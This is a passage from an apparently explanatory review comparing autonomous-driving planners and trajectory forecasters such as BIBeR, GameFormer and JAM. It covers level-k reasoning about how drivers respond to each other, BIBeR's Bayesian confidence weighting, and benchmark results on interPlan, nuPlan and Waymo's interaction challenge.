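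If the drivers update in turn, the turning driver responds to a car that is going and yields. The oncoming driver then has no reason to change, so the game settles after one round. As with level-0 behaviour, the modeller's choice of starting point and update order determines who goes first. If both drivers start by going, whoever updates first yields, and if both start by waiting, whoever updates first goes.

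Like GameFormer, ReWAM updates all cars together, but its training on recorded outcomes can prevent the flipping.

### How BIBeR plans

BIBeR starts with a fixed set of candidate paths. A rule-based generator proposes 128 for the automated car, in its own lane and the neighbouring ones and at different speeds. A network that forecasts each car separately supplies five possible futures for every other car. Each candidate has a weight, and the cars take turns to update their weights, with the automated car first. The update is

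$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}}\; e^{\,c R}$$

where *R* is the candidate's reward, given the current weights of everyone else's candidates, and *c* is a confidence between 0 and 1. If one candidate's reward is 1 higher than another's and *c* = 1, its relative weight grows by a factor of 2.7 each round. After ten rounds, BIBeR chooses the automated car's most probable path.

Each update therefore shifts a car gradually towards its best response. The penalty for colliding or coming too close applies to every car, but the rewards for progress and comfort apply only to the automated car. In the crossing game, the oncoming driver would gain nothing from going first, so the rounds could only push that driver towards keeping out of the way. The order of updates also mattered. When the automated car updated last, it mostly adapted to the others and performed much worse.

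The confidence term *c* guards against assuming too much cooperation. For each other car, BIBeR compares the latest observed position with two earlier forecasts, one from the rounds of responses and one from the original predictor. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate *c*, the probability that the response-based forecast is the better one. If both forecasts start at 50% and the car turns out to be 0.5 metres from the response-based forecast and 1.5 metres from the original, then with a spread of 1 metre, *c* rises to 0.73. If the other driver keeps going when the response-based forecast had them slowing, *c* falls and the updates become weaker.

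The Michigan planners also use Bayes' rule to interpret the other car's motion, but they estimate which of two reasoning levels its driver has. BIBeR estimates whether its model of mutual responses works for the other driver, so it doesn't assume that driver has a level.

### The gain on lane changes

BIBeR scored 70.03 on the lane-change scenes of interPlan, a hand-designed benchmark that requires interaction. This is a reported 11% improvement over the 63.40 scored by SPDM, the planner that generates BIBeR's candidates. SPDM assumes that other cars keep a constant velocity and that the automated car can't influence them. This comparison is much better controlled than most in the field, because both planners use the same candidates and differ mainly in how they treat the other cars.

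The lane-change set has only 30 scenes. BIBeR kept a safe time to collision in 26 of them and SPDM in 20, and BIBeR had a collision in one fewer scene. BIBeR made slightly less progress and drove less comfortably, so its gain comes mostly from keeping a safe time to collision in six more scenes.

The gain also depends on how the other cars behave. In that test, a learned model controlled them, which the researchers consider more realistic. When the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model instead, BIBeR scored 81.17 and SPDM 84.07. A version of BIBeR that first filters its candidates with constant-velocity forecasts scored 84.53. SPDM also outscored BIBeR on nuPlan's everyday scenes with learned traffic, by 88.53 to 87.36 on Val14 and by 89.50 to 86.50 on the random set. Reasoning about responses seems to help when the cars have to negotiate for a gap and the simulated drivers respond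 somewhat as people do, but it can lower scores a little in other cases.

In the same comparison, GameFormer scored 21 on the full interPlan set, while PDM-Closed, which doesn't model interaction, scored 42 and the filtered version of BIBeR scored 60. These planners differ in many ways, so GameFormer's low score doesn't show that levels are harmful, but it does show that building level-k into a network doesn't guarantee good driving in interactive scenes.

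BIBeR worked better with separate forecasts than with joint ones. When the researchers replaced its predictor with a joint network based on GameFormer's planner, with no decoding levels above the first forecast, its score on interPlan fell from 55.59 to 49.37. They suggest that a joint forecast fixes one order of passing, even if a different order would suit the automated car better. Schumann and colleagues found that joint forecasting seemed to help a network predict who yields at a roundabout. The two results are compatible, because a planner can use separate forecasts as options and work out the joint outcome itself.

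The number of rounds BIBeR needs also depends on the scene. On the hard nuPlan scenes, it converged after an average of 1.33 rounds when the car was stationary in traffic and 2.22 rounds at left turns. Most of the improvement came in the first round. These figures measure how quickly the calculation converges, not how many steps of level-k reasoning human drivers use.

### Strong models without levels

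Parallel ModeSeq, which won Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge, has six decoding layers and no reasoning levels. *Mode-as-Sequence* tested the output after each layer of a related network that forecasts one car at a time. The early layers brought the largest gains, and later ones added less and less. GameFormer and ReWAM show the same pattern. Because it also appears in a network that forecasts one car at a time, the pattern is not evidence that the layers reason about other drivers.

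Parallel ModeSeq is also far from solving the conflict over who goes first. In 13% of its most confident forecasts for vehicles and 29% for pedestrians, a road user overlaps with another or with something else. These overlaps include collisions with third parties, so the rates don't measure how often the model forecasts both cars in a pair going at once.

*IMPACT* (Sun, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that forecasts each road user's broad intention along with its path. The network took second place in the same challenge. Its mAP of 0.266 is nearly twice GameFormer's, though its average position error is slightly larger. Waymo had changed some metrics in the meantime, but the difference in mAP is large enough to suggest that identifying the likely intention helps a network rank its predicted futures.

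*HYPE* (Yu, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner in which influence runs one way, the design that Huang and colleagues had criticised. For each of three candidate plans, a network forecasts which parts of the road other traffic will occupy if the automated car follows that plan. A search then refines the plans and picks the best. In 200 nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic, the planner collided in one scene, compared with three for PDM-Closed and five for DTPP, which also makes its forecasts depend on the car's plan. Its overall score nearly matched PDM-Closed's (0.913 against 0.915). This kind of reactive traffic favours a planner built on the assumption that others will adapt.

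In *JAM*, Lin, He and colleagues (2025) provide the closest comparison with GameFormer. Their network first forecasts each road user separately, using 64 queries that cover different kinds of movement, then uses those forecasts to make a single joint one. They trained GameFormer from its published code alongside their own models and tested them all on Waymo's interacting pairs.

| Network | minADE (m) | mAP | Parameters (millions) |
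|---|---|---|---|
| One joint draft, one revision | 0.919 | 0.121 | 10.5 |
| GameFormer, several revisions | 0.901 | 0.131 | 13.5 |
| JAM, separate drafts, one revision | 0.870 | 0.153 | 12.2 |

GameFormer's repeated revisions beat a single revision of a joint draft. JAM did better still by starting from more varied drafts and revising them once, though it took 17.8 milliseconds per forecast compared with 13.7. The quality of the first draft therefore seems to matter more than the number of revisions, much as a level-k model's predictions depend heavily on its level-0 behaviour.

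JAM also resembles a level-k model with just one level above level 0. Its first stage forecasts each car without considering the others' future movements, and its second stage responds to those forecasts. Lin and colleagues don't describe it this way and didn't need the theory to build it. If they had given the network a game-theoretic name, readers might have taken its scores as evidence for one step of reasoning.
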